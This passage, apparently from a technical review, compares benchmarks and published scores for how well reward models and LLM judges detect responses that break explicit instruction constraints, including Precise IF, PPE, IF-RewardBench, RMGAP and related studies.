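With both datasets, a reward model built on the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.2% on Precise IF, and one built on the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions scored 44.4%. The two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same pair of scores. Each gap is 13 prompts, so neither would be convincing alone, but together they suggest that a reward model inherits some ability to recognize when a response breaks an instruction from the underlying language model.

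A larger base model did not bring the same improvement. Trained on the same data, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 41.9%, slightly below the 8B version, although it scored seven points higher on factuality. The effect of the training data varied with the base model. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, either dataset alone gave 31.9% and the two together gave 44.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Tulu data alone gave 45.0%, and adding the Skywork data barely changed the score. None of these reward models, all trained on general preference data, scored above 45%.

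### Scores from 2026

RewardBench 2 remains in use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) includes it among its tests. The top of the ranking has changed little. In June, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models and found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B still had the highest average of any trained reward model, 84.1%. The paper's own system, a Qwen3.5-27B judge that can consult checklists and run checking programs, averaged 85.0%. But Precise IF is only one of six subsets, so a 12-point gain on it would raise the average by just 2 points. A model with an average in the mid-80s could therefore be anything from mediocre to very good on constraints.

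*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports separate Precise IF scores for judges available in April. Each judge read one answer at a time, wrote a short explanation and rated the answer from 1 to 10. Lail and Markham also tried averaging eight ratings per answer, and adding a one-sentence instruction to focus on whether the answer satisfied every explicit constraint and formatting requirement.

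| Judge | One rating | Average of eight | Average of eight, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.0% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.1% | 52.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | not reported | 40.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not reported | 64.4% | 68.1% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as a failure, whereas Malik and colleagues gave judges partial credit for ties. Lail and Markham also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped with counting and spelling. The intervals for the GPT-5.4 family are again 7 to 8 points either way.

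Across all the subsets, GPT-5.4 tied answers for first place in 20.4% of examples when it rated each answer once, and in 4.5% when each score was the average of eight ratings. Since the answers in Precise IF are of similar quality, a judge that rates a compliant and a violating answer equally has either missed the violation or deducted less than one point for it. Averaging can recover a deduction too small to appear in a single whole-number rating.

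Adding a sentence that told the judge to look for violations had only a small effect. With a single rating, GPT-5.4 went from 34.0% to 32.1%, a change well within the noise, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 38.1% to 44.5%. If these judges were noticing violations but giving them too little weight, the sentence should have produced a large gain. The small effect suggests that they often failed to notice the violations.

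Small reward models did even worse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports results for eight reward models, trained with four methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They scored between 21.2% and 33.1% on Precise IF, and seven of the eight were within the range expected from guessing. The four larger models did better on safety, scoring between 44.4% and 66.4%.

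Writing out a judgment first does not guarantee a better result. In *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), four generative reward models from the RM-R1 and RRM families scored 20.6% to 36.7% on 60 of the Precise IF prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model used as a judge, scored 45.0%, and 56.7% when it first wrote a list of criteria for each prompt.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

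PPE takes its prompts and verifiers from IFEval. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had each of four language models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) write 32 answers per prompt for up to 500 IFEval prompts. The verifiers marked every answer right or wrong. They generally discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right, then sampled 128 sets of answers per model, 512 in all. Because IFEval has only 541 prompts, many prompts must appear more than once, with answers from different models.

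For the main accuracy figure, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each set, each with one right and one wrong answer, and counted how often the reward model preferred the right one. Guessing gives 50%. The results on IFEval were poor, even for models that did well on mathematics:

| Model | IFEval pairs | MATH pairs |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 64% | 73% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 63% | 65% |
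| Athene-RM-70B | 62% | 79% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 (best prompt) | 58% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini (best prompt) | 56% | 81% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 63% |
| Baseline that scores by length | 52% | 50% |

The sampling error is smaller than on Precise IF, at 2 to 4 points either way, depending on how similar the five pairs from one set are. Even the best reward model ranked the violating answer first in more than a third of pairs. The judges did no better than the scalar models on IFEval, although Claude 3.5 was well ahead on mathematics.

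An accuracy on pairs looks higher than an accuracy on sets of four, so the two benchmarks need a common scale. One rough way is to extend the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers. If the compliant answer leads three equally good violating ones by d, then

$$P(\text{first of four}) = \frac{e^d}{e^d+3}, \qquad P(\text{wins one pair}) = \frac{e^d}{e^d+1}$$

Under this assumption, a score of 66.3% on Precise IF corresponds to winning about 86% of pairs. Two older Skywork models have scores on both tests. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.5% on Precise IF, equivalent to about 69% of pairs, compared with 61% on PPE. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 40.3% on Precise IF, equivalent to about 67% of pairs, compared with 54% on PPE.

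PPE therefore seems harder for these models, even though its constraint types are older and simpler. Two features could explain this. An IFEval prompt can contain up to three constraints, so a wrong answer may have met two and narrowly missed the third. And although each pair again comes from a single language model, nobody checked that the two answers were equally good, so the answer that violates a constraint is sometimes better written. PPE doesn't mark such pairs, and its accuracy figure averages over all pairs.

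### Saturation and overlap with training data

Models still have a lot of room to improve on Precise IF. The best published score without help from the benchmark's own examples is 68.1%, from Claude Haiku 4.5 with averaged ratings and the added sentence. That score is hardly distinguishable from Skywork's 66.3%. The safety subset has far less room left, with scores of up to 96.9%.

Yue and colleagues report a higher score, but they used part of the subset to get it. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 100 of the 160 prompts with the correct answers, and had it write and refine reusable instructions for judging constraints. With these instructions and no change to its weights, its score on the other 60 prompts rose from 45.0% to 76.1%. The margin of error on the 76.1% is about 11 points either way because the test set is small, but the 31-point gain is much larger than that. The same method raised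 the smaller Qwen3-8B's score only from 30.0% to 42.8%.

Familiarity with the kind of example in Precise IF can thus raise a capable judge's score by up to 30 points, so it is important to know what reward models have trained on. The IFBench constraint types and their checking programs are public, so a developer could easily generate training pairs for the types that Precise IF uses. Malik and colleagues screened their prompts for overlap with twenty other benchmarks, but that does not prevent training on the constraint types.

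It isn't clear whether any leading reward model has done so. Skywork's first reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.5% and its second scored 66.3%. The gain could come from pairs about constraints or from better preference data in general. The second-generation model built on Qwen3-8B scored only 50.0%, so if the two second-generation models trained on much the same data, overlap alone cannot explain the top score. A developer could answer the question by writing new constraint types, keeping them out of training, and comparing scores on old and new types.

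### Better-written violations and other gaps

Precise IF keeps quality equal, so it doesn't test cases like the two tide answers, where the answer that violates the constraint is also the more attractive one. By the formula above, a score of 66.3% corresponds to a lead of about 1.8 for the compliant answer. If polish gave each violating answer an advantage of 1.5 (an invented figure), that lead would shrink to about 0.3 and the expected score would fall to about 30%, barely better than guessing. A reward model could rank first on Precise IF and still choose the violating answer most of the time when that answer is clearly better written.

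A reward model that guesses would average 25% accuracy, but one that ignores the constraint might not. If the constraint is to put an emoji after every sentence, for example, a reward model that generally scores emoji low would rank the compliant answer last whether or not it took the constraint into account. Other constraints may require features that reward models already score highly. Researchers could measure this effect by deleting the constraint from each prompt and scoring the same four answers again. The difference between the two accuracies would show how much the constraint contributed.

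The score doesn't show which of several possible causes led to a wrong ranking. A reward model may fail on a spelling rule, such as avoiding the letter u, because it can't detect violations, even if it would heavily penalize any it did detect. Emoji rules don't require knowledge of spelling, so results by constraint type would help separate the causes, but 160 prompts spread over dozens of types would give only a few examples of each.

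Each Precise IF prompt also has only one added constraint, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model can weigh one violation against another. For example, a user may set a word limit, a format and a forbidden word, and get answers that each break a different rule. PPE includes prompts with several constraints but treats an answer that breaks one the same as an answer that breaks all of them. Neither benchmark covers soft constraints. Wen and colleagues' IF-RewardBench has several constraints per prompt, including soft ones, but its labels come from people. Chen and colleagues list only a weak correlation on IF-RewardBench for the Skywork model that leads on Precise IF.

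## Benchmark tests with answers labelled by people

Wen and colleagues published IF-RewardBench in March 2026. It has 842 instructions, 6,011 answers from 16 language models, and a verdict on whether each answer meets each constraint. The average instruction contains 5.4 constraints, both hard and soft.

### How IF-RewardBench works

The instructions come from existing benchmarks, from real use of chat systems, and from a language model that added constraints to simpler requests. Slightly under half (393) are single requests, and the others include an earlier conversation or a system prompt. Each instruction has a checklist of its constraints. If the source had no checklist, a language model drafted one. Annotators then corrected all the checklists by hand.

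Each instruction has eight answers, which, as in Precise IF, all come from a single model. Two annotators independently judged every constraint, and a third person settled their disagreements and rechecked about a third of the other answers. But for the 218 instructions from the three source benchmarks that have checking programs, Wen and colleagues used those programs first and had annotators review the results later.

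The verdicts determine which answers rank above others. Answer v beats answer u only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one:

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k, \qquad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for some } k$$

where j is 1 if the answer meets constraint k and 0 if it does not. Four answers to the tides prompt show how this works:

| Answer | Under 100 words | No bullet points | No "gravity" |
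|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Met | Met | Met |
| Polished | Met | Met | Broken |
| Long | Broken | Met | Met |
| Bulleted | Met | Broken | Broken |

The plain answer beats the other three, and the polished answer beats the bulleted one. The long answer meets more constraints than the bulleted one but doesn't beat it, because it breaks the word limit and the bulleted one doesn't. With this rule, nobody has to decide whether a word limit matters more than a forbidden word, but it also means that IF-RewardBench, like Precise IF, doesn't test whether a reward model weighs different violations sensibly.

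Two annotators reviewed each preference, and only those both judged correct stayed in the dataset. They also removed unclear cases, where both answers broke a constraint but the losing answer broke it less badly, where the answers differed a lot in style, or where the losing answer was better written. This left 71.2% of the preferences. Each instruction has 28 possible pairs, of which about 10.9 are in the final dataset. Violations that read better than the compliant answer are therefore rare in IF-RewardBench too. A bias towards long answers doesn't help a reward model either, since the preferred answer is longer in only 49% of pairs.

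### Judging constraints from a checklist

IF-RewardBench sets two tasks. In constraint assessment, a judge reads an instruction, an answer and the checklist, then gives an explanation and a verdict for each constraint. In overall assessment, it ranks whole answers without seeing the checklist. Dedicated reward models can only do the second task.

Wen and colleagues measure how well a judge detects violations with an F1 score:

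$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Negative F1 (N-F1) is the F1 score for detecting violations. Its recall R is the share of violations that the judge flags, and its precision P is the share of flagged constraints that the answer actually violated. Positive F1 is the same calculation for constraints that the answer met.

Like accuracy, positive F1 can make a useless judge look good. If a judge answers "met" every time, its precision for met constraints is 0.746, the share that people marked as met, and its recall is 1:

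$$\text{Positive F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.746 \times 1}{0.746 + 1} \approx 0.85$$

Its N-F1 is 0, because it never catches a violation. The published results look very different on the two scores:

| Judge | Positive F1 | N-F1 | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
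| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

On positive F1, Qwen3-32B is only 0.056 behind Gemini 3 Pro, but it does no better than the judge that always answers "met". On N-F1, it scores about half as high as Gemini 3 Pro. N-F1 can also mislead, because a judge that always answered "broken" would score 0.41 (precision 0.254, recall 1), which is higher than Qwen3-32B's score.

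Together, the two scores give a rough count of each kind of error. If the published averages described a single pool of 1,000 constraints, Gemini 3 Pro would miss about 100 of the 254 violations and raise about 40 false alarms. Qwen3-32B would miss about 190 and raise about 50 false alarms. Both the strong and the weak judge would therefore err mainly by letting violations through. (These are estimates, because Wen and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each instruction and then averaged.)

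By the same estimate, people would miss about 80. The human scores come from a separate group that followed the original procedure, in which a third person settled disagreements, so these scores are probably higher than a single hurried rater's.

### Ranking whole answers

The correlations in the table are Kendall correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree. They run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Ignoring ties, the correlation τ is the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. The two shares add up to 1, so

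$$\text{share of pairs ranked correctly} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Gemini 3 Pro's 0.609 therefore corresponds to ranking about 80% of pairs correctly, and the human 0.755 to about 88%. Ties complicate this for checklist scores, because a judge that misses the only violation in a pair gives both answers the same score. A correlation of about 0.61 could also come from a judge that ranks 68% of pairs correctly and 13% wrongly, and ties the other 19%.

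For overall assessment, Wen and colleagues had general language models compare every pair of answers to an instruction, then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Dedicated reward models mostly scored each answer directly. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a correlation of 0.513, which means it ordered about 76% of pairs correctly. The best of the eight dedicated reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.133, or about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

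The gap between 57% and 50% is probably real, because the margin of error would be about 3 points even if each of the 842 instructions counted as only one independent pair. Still, a best-of-N system or a training run that relies on this model would put about 43% of pairs in the wrong order. The three generative reward models did even worse, at 0.072 or less.

General models usually ranked answers better with the checklist, but the advantage depends on the kind of instruction:

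| Judge | All, checklist | All, whole answers | Single requests, checklist | Single requests, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.189 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 | – | 0.153 |

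On single requests, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without the checklist, and GPT-5 mini did equally well with or without it. Most of the checklist's benefit for these three models came from multi-turn and system-prompt instructions. This fits Wen and colleagues' explanation that judges have trouble picking the constraints out of complex instructions. A strong judge can usually find the constraints in a single request without help.

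The comparison also favors whole-answer ranking by giving it more model calls. Ranking seven answers takes 21 pairwise comparisons, but scoring them by checklist takes only seven assessments. A developer could run each checklist several times with the same number of calls.

### Why reward models do better on RewardBench 2

The same Skywork model had the highest published Precise IF score among the leading models on RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues ran several models on both benchmarks and on IFBench (Tsinghua), so their results can be compared directly. The table converts the Precise IF scores to pairwise equivalents with the Bradley-Terry formula used earlier, and converts the correlations with the formula above.

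| Model | Precise IF score | Precise IF, as pairs | IFBench (Tsinghua), pairs | IF-RewardBench, single requests, as pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 92% | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 88% | 76% | 76% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 84% | 63% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.8% | 66% | 60% | 55% |

All four models do worse on IF-RewardBench, but Skywork loses 27 points, while the others lose 10 to 13. The conversion doesn't seem to explain Skywork's larger drop. If Skywork reliably picked the right answer on some Precise IF prompts and picked at random on the rest, its score would still correspond to getting about 76% of pairs right. Long conversations and system prompts don't explain the drop either, since the last column covers only single requests.

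One likely reason for the gap is the number of constraints. Each Precise IF prompt adds one rule, which an answer either follows or breaks. In IF-RewardBench, two answers may differ on only one of five or more constraints, and the better answer may break another. The kinds of constraint matter too, since IF-RewardBench also covers style, persona and content. Any overlap between Skywork's training data and the rules in Precise IF would widen the gap.

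Testing Skywork on a subset of IF-RewardBench could separate these explanations. The benchmark takes 90 of its instructions from IFBench (Ai2), which also supplied the constraints for Precise IF. If Skywork still ranked about 84% of pairs correctly on those 90 instructions, the other constraint types would be the main cause of its low score on the full benchmark. If it did badly on them too, the cause would have to be how the two benchmarks build their prompts and pairs.

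*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of the pairs, the violating answer is meant to look appealing. For many of these, a weak model answered the instruction, while a stronger source supplied a polished answer to a similar but different instruction. The researchers mainly kept pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got wrong, then checked them by hand.

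With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 73.1% of these adversarial pairs. It reached 82.8% when the prompt included general rules, along with criteria and a reference answer that GPT-4 had written itself for each instruction. In the newer tests by Wen and colleagues, Skywork, a scalar reward model, scored 88.1% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7%. So a scalar reward model can reject a well-written answer to the wrong task, but it does far worse when both answers address the right task and one breaks a smaller rule.

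Such differences between datasets are common. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models with 15 judging methods on four human-labelled datasets. The order of the models was largely the same across judging methods, and weaker models gained more from better methods, but results did not always agree across datasets. A developer choosing a reward model for constraints should therefore test it on more than one benchmark. If only one is practical, IF-RewardBench may be the best choice, since it also tracked success in best-of-8 selection more closely than the older tests.

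### Which constraints are harder to judge

Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, and worst on style and on situation, which includes playing a persona. These last two types also showed the largest gaps between judges and people. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no judgments may not suit them. Judges also had more trouble with constraints that apply only under a condition, such as "if the painting contains an animal, write in English", and with instructions that set several tasks in sequence.

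These judges could write out their counts when checking numerical constraints, which scalar reward models cannot do. They also had instructions to accept any length within 10% of a stated target, which removes some close cases.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts in *RubricEval* and found that the difficulty of counting depends on the judge. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was right on 88.6% of quantity limits and 77.6% of persona constraints. GPT-4o, which gave only a rationale first, was right on 68.7% of quantity limits and 72.0% of persona constraints.

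Rankings also became less accurate as the number of constraints rose. This would happen even if every constraint were equally easy to judge. Suppose a judge gets each verdict right 90% of the time, independently. To compare two answers on two constraints, it makes four verdicts, and the chance that all are right is 66%. With five constraints it makes ten verdicts, and the chance falls to 35%. Some of the errors cancel out, but others produce a tie or reverse the order.

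Answers from stronger models were also harder to rank. Wen and colleagues think this is because those answers are better and more alike. A judge that works well at the start of reinforcement learning may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

### Reasoning, voting and one constraint at a time

Wen and colleagues tested two ways of using more computation for each judgment: extended reasoning and taking the majority verdict from several runs. To see how much extended reasoning contributed, they switched it off in two models.

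| Setting | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, whole answers | Qwen3-32B, checklist | Qwen3-32B, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.106 |
| Extended reasoning | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Majority of seven runs | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |

Reasoning helped in every case, most of all when GLM-4.6 worked through a checklist. Majority voting helped less than reasoning when the judge used a checklist, but more when it judged whole answers, and using more than seven runs brought no further gain. Voting can correct errors that vary from run to run, but it can't catch a violation that the judge misses nearly every time. Even with seven votes, GLM-4.6 scored below the 0.519 that GPT-5 mini reached in one run.

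A judge can also check each constraint in a separate call. Pan and colleagues compared this with judging the whole checklist at once, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met constraints and on broken ones. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. With reasoning, checking constraints separately raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's from 69.9% to 77.4%.

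These gains may be overstated, because the way Pan and colleagues built RubricEval favors separate calls. They had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the constraints on which the models disagreed, so every case in the benchmark had already proved difficult for whole-checklist judging. The models then judged each remaining constraint separately, and if all four agreed, their verdict became the label.

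IF-RewardBench has neither problem, but its judges assessed the whole checklist in one reply. Wen and colleagues chose this method because it costs less and, according to earlier work, suits reasoning models. Running the same judges on IF-RewardBench with one call per constraint would show how much accuracy this method loses.

### Newer judges

Few newer dedicated reward models have been tested on IF-RewardBench, but general models have improved quickly on it. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a whole-answer correlation of 0.411 for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3-32B, an older and slightly larger model from the same family, scored 0.129. These correlations correspond to ranking about 71% and 56% of answer pairs correctly.

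Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.524 overall and 0.619 on single requests when it used the instruction-following version of Skill-RM, which includes checklists and checking tools. Both scores are slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, but 0.524 still corresponds to ranking only about 76% of pairs correctly.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested other recent judges on 653 constraints. Annotators labelled each one "yes", "partial" or "no", depending on whether the answer met it. In one example, the instruction is to write two sentences without the letter e, and the answer is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It gets a "yes" for the number of sentences and for grammar, and a "no" for the banned letter.

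People answered "yes" for 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that always said "yes", and therefore never detected a violation, would be 85.0% accurate. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.9%, so accuracy alone would rank both below that judge.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, gives a fairer comparison. A judge that always said "yes" would score 0.31, against 0.637 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.616 for GPT-5.2 and 0.598 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Representative judges did well on "yes", worse on "no" and worst on "partial", which they often marked as "yes". With only 65 "no" and 33 "partial" labels, small differences between judges mean little, but the tendency to miss violations also appeared in IF-RewardBench.

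Lee and colleagues tested four models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four, but it did not always make verdicts more stable. Over five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and on 14.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning slightly reduced this share, from 5.7% to 5.2%.

On the harder part of RubricEval, OpenAI's o3 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 84.8%, but it was also one of the two models that settled the labels. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 55.7%. These figures are less certain because the labels came from models. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160 from the whole benchmark.

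The choice of judge can also change how compliant a policy appears. Pan and colleagues had several judges score the same answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the judges checked the whole checklist in one call without reasoning, the share of constraints marked as met was 80% with GPT-4o and 55% with GPT-5.1. With reasoning and a separate call for each constraint, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

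### Disagreement between annotators

Human labels contain errors and differences of opinion too. In the first round of labelling for IF-RewardBench, the two annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts. Most answers meet most constraints, however, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.67. If both annotators marked violations equally often, the two figures imply that when one of them marked a violation, the other agreed only about 72% of the time.

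Kappa rose to 0.87 in the later review, which Wen and colleagues describe as almost perfect agreement. But the reviewers could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so this figure partly measures how willing they were to accept an existing label. The human ranking score of 0.755 is probably a better guide to the remaining uncertainty. Even after unclear pairs were removed, a new group of annotators reversed the official order in about 12% of pairs, ignoring ties.

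People still agree more about constraints than about general preferences. Zeng and colleagues report 94% agreement between experts on LLMBar, compared with 66% and 63% between annotators in two general preference datasets. LLMBar's figure is higher partly because the researchers changed or discarded pairs without a clear winner.

Splitting an instruction into separate questions also seems to help people agree on whether a response follows it. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 instructions divided into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. Three experts rated responses from 1 to 5 and then answered the questions. They agreed more on the questions than on the ratings, particularly for the harder instructions. The order may explain some of this difference, because the experts had already read each response when they reached the questions.

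If annotators disagree about whether a response meets a word limit, at least one of them has miscounted, and a program can check the count. But both may have good reasons for disagreeing about whether an explanation suits a nervous ten-year-old. If a judge's verdict on such a constraint differs from the official label, the judge may have missed a violation, or its verdict may match the view of a reasonable minority.

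## Experiments that change the instruction and keep the answers

When a benchmark scores each pair of answers under only one prompt, a reward model can pick the right answer because of a general preference, without checking whether it follows the instruction. Testing the same pair under the reversed instruction exposes such shortcuts, and training on reversed instructions can keep a reward model from learning them. For example, if only one of two answers about tides uses the word "gravity", a reward model that ranks them the same way when the prompt bans the word and when it requires the word must be wrong in one of the two cases.

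The earlier split of the score into c(x), a(y) and m(x,y) makes the logic exact. Let y₁ be the plain answer, y₂ the polished one, x the prompt without the ban and x′ the prompt with it. The ban changes the plain answer's lead by

$$[r(x',y_1)-r(x',y_2)]-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)] = [m(x',y_1)-m(x',y_2)]-[m(x,y_1)-m(x,y_2)]$$

Comparing the score gap between the two answers with and without the ban cancels any points an answer gets under both prompts and any points a prompt adds to both answers. Suppose the polished answer scores 1.5 points higher than the other answer without the ban and 0.5 points lower with it. The ban has then lowered its relative score by 2 points. Measuring this penalty takes four scores, one for each answer under each prompt.

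If the lead doesn't change, the ban had no effect on the comparison. If the lead shrinks but the ranking stays the same, the penalty is too small.

### Style preferences in RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark of 1,097 instances. Each instance starts from a public prompt about chat, writing, reasoning or safety. Language models write four answers in styles that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each dimension has five levels, and any two styles must differ by at least eight levels, added across the dimensions. A language model given all four answers then writes a new prompt for each one, designed to make that answer the best choice. Each new prompt also gets two paraphrases.

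One instance has four prompts that all ask for an explanation of armed robbery. One comes from someone drafting legal documents who wants a terse, highly formal answer. Another comes from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers who wants a long, casual answer. Each of the four answers is right only for its own prompt.

This symmetry fixes the score of any reward model that ignores the prompt. Such a model ranks the four answers by a(y) alone, so their order never changes. Assume that no two answers tie. The same answer then comes first under all four prompts and is right under exactly one of them, which gives a best-of-four accuracy of 25%. For pairs, take any two answers i and j. The model is right under i's prompt if a(yᵢ) > a(yⱼ), and right under j's prompt if a(yⱼ) > a(yᵢ). Exactly one of these holds, so

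$$\text{pair accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[a(y_i)>a(y_j)]+\mathbf{1}[a(y_j)>a(y_i)]\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The paraphrases only repeat the count. A general preference for long, formal or bulleted answers can't raise a reward model's scores above 50% and 25%. Precise IF doesn't offer this guarantee.

Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. "Consistency" in the table is the share of cases where all three phrasings of a prompt produce the same order of the four answers.

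| Model | Pairs | Best-of-four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
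| Any model that ignores the prompt (no ties) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best models use the prompt, but not very much. A best-of-four score of 49% is what a model would get if it followed the prompt perfectly about a third of the time and ignored it otherwise. RM-Mistral-7B, an older scalar model, scored 50.0% and 25.2%, almost exactly what a model would get without using the prompt.

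Some judges scored even lower. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rating each answer from 1 to 10, got 30.0% of pairs right. Zhou and Li count ties as errors, and whole-number ratings produce many ties, so this score is probably due more to the rating scale than to wrong rankings.

Of the two newer Skywork models, the one built on Llama 3.1 8B has a wide lead on Precise IF but scores slightly lower than the one built on Qwen3-8B on RMGAP, at 46.6% against 49.2%. So choosing the answer that obeys a code-checked rule and choosing the one whose style suits the reader appear to be partly separate abilities.

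High consistency does not imply accuracy, since a model that ignored the prompt would score perfectly. Two of the tested models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities can then serve as scores. These models got only 55% and 54% of pairs right, but their consistency was between 56% and 59%, about the same as the best scalar model's. The measure also counts a case as inconsistent if a paraphrase swaps the third and fourth answers but leaves the winner in place. This strictness and the random order in which Zhou and Li presented the answers for ranking may explain part of Qwen3-235B's low score. Even so, rewording a request changed the best scalar model's ranking in 42% of cases.

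Language models wrote the answers and prompts and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of instances. Without a human score on the same task, it is hard to know how many of the errors come from prompts that two of the answers would suit. A reward model could also score higher by matching phrases without judging style, because the model that wrote each prompt saw the answers and reused some of their wording. For example, the workshop prompt asks for someone to "break it down", and the matching answer contains "Breaking it down".

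The prompts also imply a style by describing a situation instead of stating a rule, so RMGAP tests soft constraints. A reward model that scores the casual answer highest for the lawyer has inferred the wrong style, but this error doesn't show that it would miss an explicit instruction.

### Two versions of one answer and a word limit

Word limits are explicit, and a program can check them. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test six reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models in the ordinary way on human preferences from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. For the test, GPT-4o wrote two versions of the preferred answer to each prompt, with the same meaning but different lengths. The researchers then added a fixed sentence to the prompt, such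 as "Answer the following instruction using 100 words or less", with a limit between the two lengths. Only one version meets the limit, and the two are otherwise meant to be equally good.

The ordinary reward models chose the compliant version 49.0% to 52.9% of the time, no better than a coin flip.

The length of an answer did have a large effect on the models' scores, however, even though the user's limit had almost none. On the original human preferences, three of the models agreed with people 88% to 96% of the time when the preferred answer was at least 100 words longer than the other one, but only 9% to 18% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter. A model that always picked the longer version would get every minimum right and every maximum wrong, so it would be right in about half the cases if the two kinds of limit are equally common.

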